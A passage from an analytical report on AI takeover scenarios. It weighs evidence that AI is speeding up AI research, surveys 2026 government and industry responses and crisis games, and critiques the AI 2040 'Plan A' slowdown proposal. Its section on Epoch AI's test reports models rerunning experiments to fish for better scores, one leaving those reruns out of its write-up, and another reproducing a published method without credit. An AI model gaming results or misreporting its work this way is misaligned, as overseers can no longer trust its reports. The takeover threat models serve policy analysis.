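Changing course is also important in public arguments about AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast. About two thirds of the basic disagreements over existential risk were about causes or forecasts, and only 11% were about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure.

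The two scenarios differ in whether governments might be unable or unwilling to change course. In a rapid takeover, a government might be ready to shut down every large data centre but learn of the danger a month too late. In a gradual takeover, it would have years to act, but it would have to persuade voters to give up cheaper services and faster growth while rival countries kept both.

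## How fast could AI speed up its own development?

The time governments would have to act depends partly on how strongly AI speeds up its own development. AI systems that are better at research would find improvements sooner, but the easiest improvements usually come first, so each new one takes more work to find. Progress accelerates only if AI's research speed grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

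### A small model of the feedback

Suppose AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to the quality of its software, meaning how much useful research it can do on a fixed stock of computers. Let r be the number of times quality doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

If r is 2, one doubling of effort brings two doublings of quality, so a single doubling of quality requires total effort to grow only 1.41 times (2^(1/2)). For any r, each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI doing the work is now twice as fast, so each doubling takes this many times as long as the last:

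2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months, the value of r makes an enormous difference:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time until quality is about 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | About 20 months |
| 1 | The same | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | About 27 years |

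With r = 2, even an endless series of doublings would take only about 20 months (6 ÷ (1 − 0.707)). The doublings can't go on forever, because a given computer can do only so much and researchers would eventually run out of improvements to find. So r would have to fall before the 20 months were up, and nobody knows how many doublings would come first. With r = 0.7, AI still improves itself, but more and more slowly, so self-improvement alone is not enough for an intelligence explosion.

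The model also leaves out experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas on computers, and a million of them sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula proposed by Ryan Greenblatt that allows for this, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power stays fixed, doubling the labour makes progress only 1.46 times as fast.

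With that change, each doubling in the small model takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last. For r = 2, this factor is 0.97 instead of 0.71, and a thousandfold improvement takes more than four years instead of 20 months. Progress accelerates only if r is above about 1.8. More chips would speed up progress again, but building chip factories and power stations takes years. So even if AI did all the thinking, the need for experiments could make progress fast but fairly steady instead of explosive.

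### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about the real feedback comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A METR team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

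The public part of the estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

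Whether AI progress appears to have sped up depends partly on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise no change of pace. The internal models make that reading less plausible. There could also have been both a jump and a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) had an AI system redraw METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fitted the data quite well.

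Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic and was willing to publicise the redactions, which is some reason to trust it. Still, the public evidence is much stronger for some speedup than for a doubling of speed.

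### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure is redacted.

Better training methods are one rival explanation. In 2024, OpenAI began training models to reason at length before answering, and the pace of its progress roughly doubled. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that the progress of Anthropic's models didn't roughly double until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit a year later. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because the agents weren't good enough then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation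 some support, since in April three of four measures of AI capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

This explanation fits the public scores about as well as METR's. It would also help explain why the acceleration looks smaller across all developers, since some of them had already sped up during the earlier period. It fits less well with Anthropic employees' reports about their own work, but people often misjudge how much their tools help them.

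Tadepalli accepts that AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, but argues that this would have given the company a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from computing power for experiments. If labour and experimental computing power grew in proportion, labour would account for 55% of their joint effect under Greenblatt's formula. Multiplying METR's 80% by this share attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labour, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. If so, governments could slow the feedback by limiting computing power for research. But if Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI researchers could make good use of them, AI was still an indirect cause.

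### Why doubling progress takes much more than double the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to argue that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

First, if half of past progress came from more computing power, as *AI 2027* estimates, and only software has sped up, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Second, software progress needs experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally and computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, labour has to increase by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Third, faster progress uses up the easy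 improvements sooner, so sustaining the pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates that labour has to increase roughly tenfold in total, with a lot of uncertainty.

Cotra compares a tenfold gain in this sense to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from giving each researcher nine assistants, who would get in one another's way. Anthropic employees have informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models.

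Other estimates are lower, though they cover earlier months. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implied a more than twofold gain from coding agents alone, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, and METR saw reasons to doubt even that. A rise from a twofold to a tenfold gain within a few months is possible but would be extraordinary. If AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, researchers would need far less than a tenfold gain.

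Anthropic treats a dramatic acceleration of progress as a warning sign. According to Cotra, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for this, which is progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks it has already met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

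### The AI Futures Project moves its forecast to 2027

Five days after METR published its estimate, the *AI 2027* group brought its forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They calculated that AI alone was now making progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure, since 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's figure of 1.9 is about 0.7. The group estimated that this put the real speed-up five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*.

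The forecasters mainly tried to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Roughly, a company with such an AI would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

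They used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's judgment about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Leaves out further acceleration from automation |
| Extend growth in self-reported labour gains | Mid-2028 | People may overstate their gains |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 | Leaves out further acceleration from automation |
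| Extend the growing research gain from each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 | Depends on when automation began to matter |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-times speed-up | February 2027 | Relies on runs that the model treated as very unlikely |

Most of the data behind these dates come from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The last method is also doubtful because, before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of its model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times by November 2026. Either something improbable happened or the model was wrong, and if it was wrong, its fastest runs may not be a good guide to 2027. When the forecasters also required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, it predicted a later date. They acknowledge that the model failed and that they haven't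 established why.

The update still deserves attention because people who had thought hard about the question were surprised in the same direction. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and points out that several weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

### What AI still can't do alone

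Doubling the speed of research that people direct is very different from doing research without them. METR found that AI working alone could not yet make major advances in the parts of training that matter most, although some researchers saw "signs of life".

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to carry out a whole research project by inventing a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and no internet access. Their target was the improvement achieved by a recent method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published the method too recently for either model to have seen it.

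Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for that. Sol also appeared to have copied older techniques. Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced better scores, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

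Newer models did better but didn't fully match the result, even though the paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the published method without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. These failures suggest that AI agents struggle both to think of research ideas and to carry them out. They also make AI research more expensive, since people have to check every result.

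The test covered only one method and two models, and the developers soon replaced both models. But its result agrees with *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. In each of that paper's two case studies, agents tackled the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. They did all the engineering without help, but the unpublished papers' original authors rejected both results.

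OpenAI's own figures show how uneven AI's abilities are. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but warned that overall progress would probably lag behind measures such as the number of experiments. In a second *Research acceleration* post in November, it estimated that agents had completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

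Those rates are impressive for an assistant but far too low for a researcher working alone. If a project needed five such tasks in a row and each had a 46% chance of success, the agent would complete the project about 2% of the time. At 90% per task, it would do so about 59% of the time. This calculation probably underestimates the agent's chances, because it assumes that failures are independent and that the agent never notices and fixes them. But it shows how a modest rise in reliability could suddenly make AI much more useful.

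AI could ease a shortage of computing power by choosing experiments better. A system that needed half as many experiments to reach the same result would in effect have doubled its supply of chips. But the work left to people would still limit the speed-up, as in Narayanan's example of software engineers. If people had to do a tenth of the research at their old pace, research labour could never become more than ten times as productive. The feedback model applies fully only once people no longer have to do that tenth.

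### Why Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree

Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil thinks this gap comes mostly from how much each believes in a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data, and the feedback continues through many tenfold improvements before it runs out. The world might then get ten years of progress in six months. According to Patel, Erdil thinks the evidence isn't good enough to justify much confidence in this.

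Kokotajlo thinks that companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research completely in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects current weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn, to disappear fairly quickly as a result. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

METR's report is more directly relevant to Kokotajlo's first claim than to his second. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) explains why by splitting the feedback into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, so he expects full automation sooner.

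Davidson changed his mind only slightly about the second stage, on which Erdil's doubts mostly depend. A twofold speed-up without a serious shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views about such shortages, but one could still occur later. Some improvements may also work only in very large models, so researchers would need ever larger training runs to discover them. On the third stage, Davidson sees some evidence that progress has become easier than he thought. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but far from inevitable.

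Erdil could therefore be right about the explosion even if Kokotajlo is right about 2027. If a company fully automated its research but r was below the level needed for acceleration, progress would still slow down. Kokotajlo's higher estimate requires both full automation soon and strong feedback afterwards. The evidence for early automation improved greatly in 2026, but the evidence for strong feedback is still thin.

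### Measurements to watch in 2027

Several measurements could narrow the gap between the two estimates within a year:

| Measurement | Result that would favour Kokotajlo | Result that would favour Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at leading companies | It keeps rising, for example to three or four times the old rate | It stays near twice the old rate or falls back |
| Software progress for a given amount of experimental computing power | It rises while computing power grows at its old rate | Progress speeds up only when companies add more chips |
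| Epoch AI's test, repeated with a new method the models haven't seen | AI matches the human result and reports it honestly | AI still achieves only a small part of it |
| OpenAI's success rates | High rates on tasks lasting days, including the weakest types | Steady gains on short tasks, with some types far behind |
| Human work in AI research | Companies can remove people from whole projects without slowing down | People remain essential for choosing problems and checking results |

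The first row would also help test nostalgebraist's explanation. A better training method that reached Anthropic late would cause a single lasting change in the pace of progress, whereas feedback from AI should keep increasing that pace. The second row is the most informative about an explosion, but outsiders can't measure it unless companies disclose how much computing power they use for experiments.

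For the last row, Epoch AI has divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. The lowest ratings will matter more than the average, because even a few tasks that only people can do would delay the rest.

Erdil also made predictions that are easy to check. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then. If people are still doing essential AI research at the end of 2027, Kokotajlo's forecast for that year will have been wrong, though an intelligence explosion could still happen in 2028.

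Even these results may be hard to interpret. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once models answer nearly every benchmark question correctly, their scores can barely rise, so an index built from old tests could show progress slowing when it is speeding up.

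## Would people notice and change course?

Faster AI research would leave people less time to react, but extra time helps only if they see the danger and can act on it. Both the rapid and gradual takeover scenarios assume that people fail to change course, because they learn of the danger too late or lack the will or power to act.

### Would people accept a gradual loss of control?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual scenarios portray people as far too passive. In August 2026 he argued that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe plenty of feedback that makes things worse and almost none that counteracts it. In their accounts, for example, job losses weaken workers, which makes further job losses easier. But job losses can also cause strikes and riots, or bring a hostile government to power. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power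 looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s.

People also act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to. If the public blames AI for layoffs caused by bad management, the political effect could be as strong as if AI had caused them. Jedlička imagines two camps, one of people whose jobs and investments depend on AI and one of people who have lost work or independence to it. Many in the second camp would be skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did.

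Some people would defend AI for emotional reasons. In a 2026 experiment that Jedlička describes, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. Others might rebel against an AI carer because it limited their freedom. Jedlička also doubts that every society would follow the same path to disempowerment, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government controls both its companies and public debate.

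His most original idea is the "social singularity". A technological singularity is the supposed moment when AI improves beyond human control or understanding. A social singularity happens when people react to the expected arrival of such AI strongly enough to redirect its development. This could happen years before such AI exists, and might prevent it from ever being built.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that resistance works only while people have leverage. When Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, the studios still needed scripts, but a strike by people whose work nobody needs costs their employer nothing. Protesters might also face machines instead of police officers who could sympathise with them. Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues assume AI-enhanced security forces would hold off a revolution, but he doesn't explain why those forces would fail. The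 Luddites had little lasting effect even against a state that depended on human soldiers.

The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. The social singularity helps Jedlička's case because fear of AI can spread before AI has taken away anyone's bargaining power, so resistance might come when it is most likely to work. He argues well that a smooth, unopposed decline is unlikely, but has much less evidence that resistance would succeed. He accepts that a government could crush a revolt, emerge stronger and delay change for decades.

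### What governments, companies and voters did in 2026

Many people have already noticed. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

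The US government also showed that it could act quickly. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called only for a voluntary framework, under which officials could examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order had explicitly not required licensing. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the resulting arrangement as a licensing system in practice.

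This is strong evidence that governments can control a leading AI company. But the withdrawal lasted only 19 days, and withdrawing a model from customers may not stop its developer from using it to build the next one, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders can't easily judge whether officials are reducing a danger or using a new power for its own sake.

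Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor, but he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

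Amodei's waiting period would address the gap that the June withdrawal left open, but it would not slow progress very much. If a company produces a much stronger model every six months, waiting another two or three months each time would reduce its pace by between a quarter and a third. If its pace had recently doubled, as METR estimates Anthropic's has, it would still be moving 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as before the doubling. It would slow even less if researchers kept working with the older model during the wait.

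So far the companies have agreed only to voluntary measures. In September they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

These steps would be a reasonable start if AI took decades to transform society, but they look late if the *AI 2027* group's latest forecast is right. In November 2026 the group moved its dates earlier, predicting that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The auditors would then have only months to learn their job, with no law to back them up. The steps also deal almost entirely with dangerous models. None would protect people's wages or political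 influence, so 2026 provides much less evidence that governments would correct a gradual takeover.

### What crisis games add

Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so researchers use role-playing exercises to study how people might respond. RAND runs two-hour exercises about the "day after" artificial general intelligence. Ten to sixteen players usually take the roles of the US president's senior national security advisers. They recommend a response to a crisis, then do so again after events have moved on. The format requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many different groups. Rich Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

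Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four sessions of a game whose scenario comes close to a rapid takeover. In the first turn, a massive cyberattack hits the United States, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents, which are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Nobody knows the agents' goals.

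The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought the government might find it nearly impossible to respond effectively to rogue agents that had already spread so far. The players wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system, but noted that most of these experts work for private companies. They also wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure, and said the government had done too little to plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines.

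These sessions are useful evidence about what officials lack, but weaker evidence about whether a real government would fail, because the designers decided how far the agents had spread before the players could act. The designers also told the players who was responsible, which might be the hardest thing to establish in a real crisis. The sessions end with advice to the president, so they can't show whether the advice would have worked. Smith and colleagues plan to run each scenario many more times before judging which policies are best.

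Other RAND scenarios have larger samples but concern different dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus starts a pandemic. A pandemic is easier to notice than an AI system that waits before acting or a slow loss of influence. A two-hour format suits sudden crises and would be hard to adapt to a decline in which no particular day calls for an emergency meeting.

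Intelligence Rising, a longer-running role-playing game, explores how AI might develop. It grew out of the survey in which Avin identified role-play as perhaps the most promising way to explore AI futures, provided it was realistic and drew on data. Facilitators have overseen 43 games over four years. They found that races to build AI tended to destabilise the game world, that avoiding catastrophe depended on international cooperation, and that players struggled to reconcile the interests of companies and countries.

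These patterns come from the facilitators' own observations. The rules of any such game also reflect its designers' beliefs about how quickly AI improves and what happens to those who cut corners, so a disaster in the game is weak evidence that the same race would end in disaster in reality. The players' behaviour is more informative, because a game shows whether people with different interests find a way to cooperate, whereas in a written scenario one team decides what every government does.

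### AI 2040: a story in which people change course

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the fullest scenario of people correcting course in time. It recommends a policy called Plan A, then tries to predict what would happen if governments adopted it, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. Anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a detailed and plausible story in which it succeeds, because most AI proposals seem workable until someone fills in the details. Someone proposing a treaty to pause AI, for instance, has to decide who counts the chips and what to do about the ones nobody can find.

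In the story, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 US presidential election. In 2029 the new president proposes a deal to China, and China accepts. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the scenario assumes America will make wise choices but requires every other country to behave believably. China fears unemployment and loss of control as much as the United States does. It is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

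The two governments don't trust each other, so they begin with chips, which they can check. Only a few companies make advanced chips, and the largest data centres are too big to hide. Each country declares its chips and lets the other inspect them. In *What Is AI 2040?*, Hamamoto (2026) says companies stop all new training for the first year but can keep running existing models. Alexander reports the scenario's estimate that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips.

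Research resumes in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow progress whenever they need more time to be confident of safety, companies publish almost all their AI research, other companies and countries catch up, and everyone keeps the option of reversing the build-up. Capabilities stop rising in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. AI systems then work on alignment in guarded data centres while systems from rival companies monitor them. In 2040 governments trust AI enough to hand over some of their most dangerous powers, such as control of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

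Plan A proposes a delay of about ten years, partly in the belief that a much longer one would fail. Some arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow held for decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might also be able to start a secret intelligence explosion in little more than a decade. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until a university could train an AI that once required a data centre the size of a city. Plan A would still allow the pause to continue if alignment remained unsolved.

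The scenario compares Plan A with several alternatives. Hamamoto gives the range of probabilities that five of the authors assign to each plan, along with Eli Lifland's estimates of what would happen if the United States attempted it starting in early 2029.

| Plan | What the United States does | Chance that it happens | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI |
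|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | About 6 years | 72% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 8–15% | 2–3 years | 50% |
| C+ | Regulates its own companies | 8–25% | About 1.5 years | 45% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | About 1.1 years | 40% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25–50% | About 1 year | 25% |

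Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but they allow a rough estimate of what persuasion might achieve. If campaigners made Plan A ten percentage points more likely and Plan D ten points less likely, the chance of avoiding a takeover would rise by almost five points (0.1 × 47). The authors also think a partly successful version of the plan would help. In an interview for Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A, which is lower than Lifland's estimate implies. He called the plan "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but considered every alternative worse.

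### Critics of Plan A

Some critics dispute the danger that the plan is meant to prevent. The journalist Timothy Lee, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doesn't believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and finds it hard to discuss the plan with people who do. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, objects to the plan's economics even if the technology works as described. Hamamoto reports that US output grows by about 50% in 2032 alone. Kokotajlo and his co-authors admit they are uncertain about such numbers. The deal doesn't depend on them, but the plan's generous payments to citizens do.

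By contrast, Nate Soares expects people who use AI to help with alignment work to settle on wrong answers and push ahead anyway, so he would prefer to stop. His colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, but let people keep using current, safe AI. The AI Futures Project sympathises with a full halt but thinks governments would find it harder to accept and sustain. Soares still sees some value in Plan A, because it might produce warnings that persuade leaders to stop.

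The diplomacy also has a serious gap. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the scenario explains how each country would regulate its companies but not how the two governments would settle disputes about what to prohibit. For example, a Chinese company might want to test a promising method that American officials considered dangerous. Two rivals would be unlikely to make themselves so vulnerable to each other without first agreeing on a procedure for settling such disputes. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, acknowledges similar uncertainty about how the United States would govern itself under the plan.

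Richard Ngo, who consulted on the scenario, thinks it focuses too much on the race with China. He expects AI to disrupt politics in both countries well before superintelligence, which would make their leaders cautious for domestic reasons. This is close to Jedlička's social singularity, and the events of 2026 give it some support. Kokotajlo has moved in the same direction and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, since much of China's progress builds on American work.

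### When one remedy makes another danger worse

Plan A limits software improvements while computing power keeps growing. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson warns that the extra chips could make any later intelligence explosion far faster. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much computing power as when the deal began, and by 2040 about 10,000 times as much. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase speeds up an explosion about fivefold. An explosion that would have lasted a year at the start of the deal would last about two weeks in 2033 (365 ÷ 5²) and less than a day in 2040 (365 ÷ 5⁴).

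These figures depend heavily on the assumption of five. Larsen's best guess is six, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 3.5 and 8. Across that range, the explosion in 2033 would take between six days and a month. Even a month would give governments very little time to find out what was happening and agree on a response.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without the deal. If a takeover were almost certain anyway, Davidson argues, speeding it up would do little additional harm. But if shortages of computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion, Plan A could create the danger it was designed to avoid. People who doubt such an explosion, as Ege Erdil does, therefore have much less reason to support the plan than people who share Kokotajlo's fears.

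One proposal for dealing with the extra chips is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. A country that broke the deal would lose its computing power. Davidson doubts that the other side would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody attacks, but under this plan a government would have to attack, knowing that it would lose its own data centres in return. The government would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

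He suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres of a country that cheated, without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also give AI military authority that makes a rapid takeover easier.

A pause can also concentrate power, because somebody has to enforce it. Under Plan B, the president ends up controlling a single project that combines the main American AI companies. One commenter on the launch post argued that any government that really believed in superintelligence would take over the companies, whatever the plan said. Officials who can stop a dangerous model can also stop a political opponent's model, so secret rules like those of 2026 would be a poor basis for a longer pause.

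Plan A tries to avoid this by making research public and letting dozens of companies catch up. But then more groups could start an intelligence explosion, and any of them could quickly adopt a published method that regulators had banned. China would also come much closer to the American level. Davidson thinks that if the deal then collapsed and China won the race, the likely result would be a single global dictator. He still expects Plan A to reduce the risk of AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

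The plan could even speed up gradual disempowerment. Rodriguez and Cox note that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Everyone else can live very well on a citizens' dividend, but they rely on the government to keep paying it. Alexander explains that trustworthy AI advisers are expected to help voters and politicians choose good policies. This might work, though it would leave people dependent on AI for both their income and their political judgment. By 2040, in Hamamoto's summary, people have handed over so much that they could no longer shut AI down if they wanted to. Ngo and Mowshowitz would prefer a slower handover, but that would also leave more time for the agreement to break down.

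When remedies conflict like this, it makes sense to begin with the ones that are easiest to undo. Davidson leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly, but isn't sure this is safer. Better software leaks easily to secret projects, and the resulting AI may reason in ways people can't read. But if this approach proved unsafe, governments could build more data centres, whereas persuading them to demolish thousands of profitable ones would be very hard.

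## Detail, probability and bias in scenario reasoning

The AI Futures Project values detailed stories because they expose gaps in a policy. But detail can also mislead, because readers tend to find a story more believable as its author adds causes and motives, even though every addition makes the whole story less likely to come true.

Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two things both happen never exceeds the probability of either one alone. People who judge the combination more probable commit the conjunction fallacy. For example, "China steals an American AI model and the two governments begin an arms race" can't be more probable than "the two governments begin an arms race", because the second statement covers every future in the first and others besides.

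### How a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 Canadian undergraduates about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, but 85% of the students chose it.

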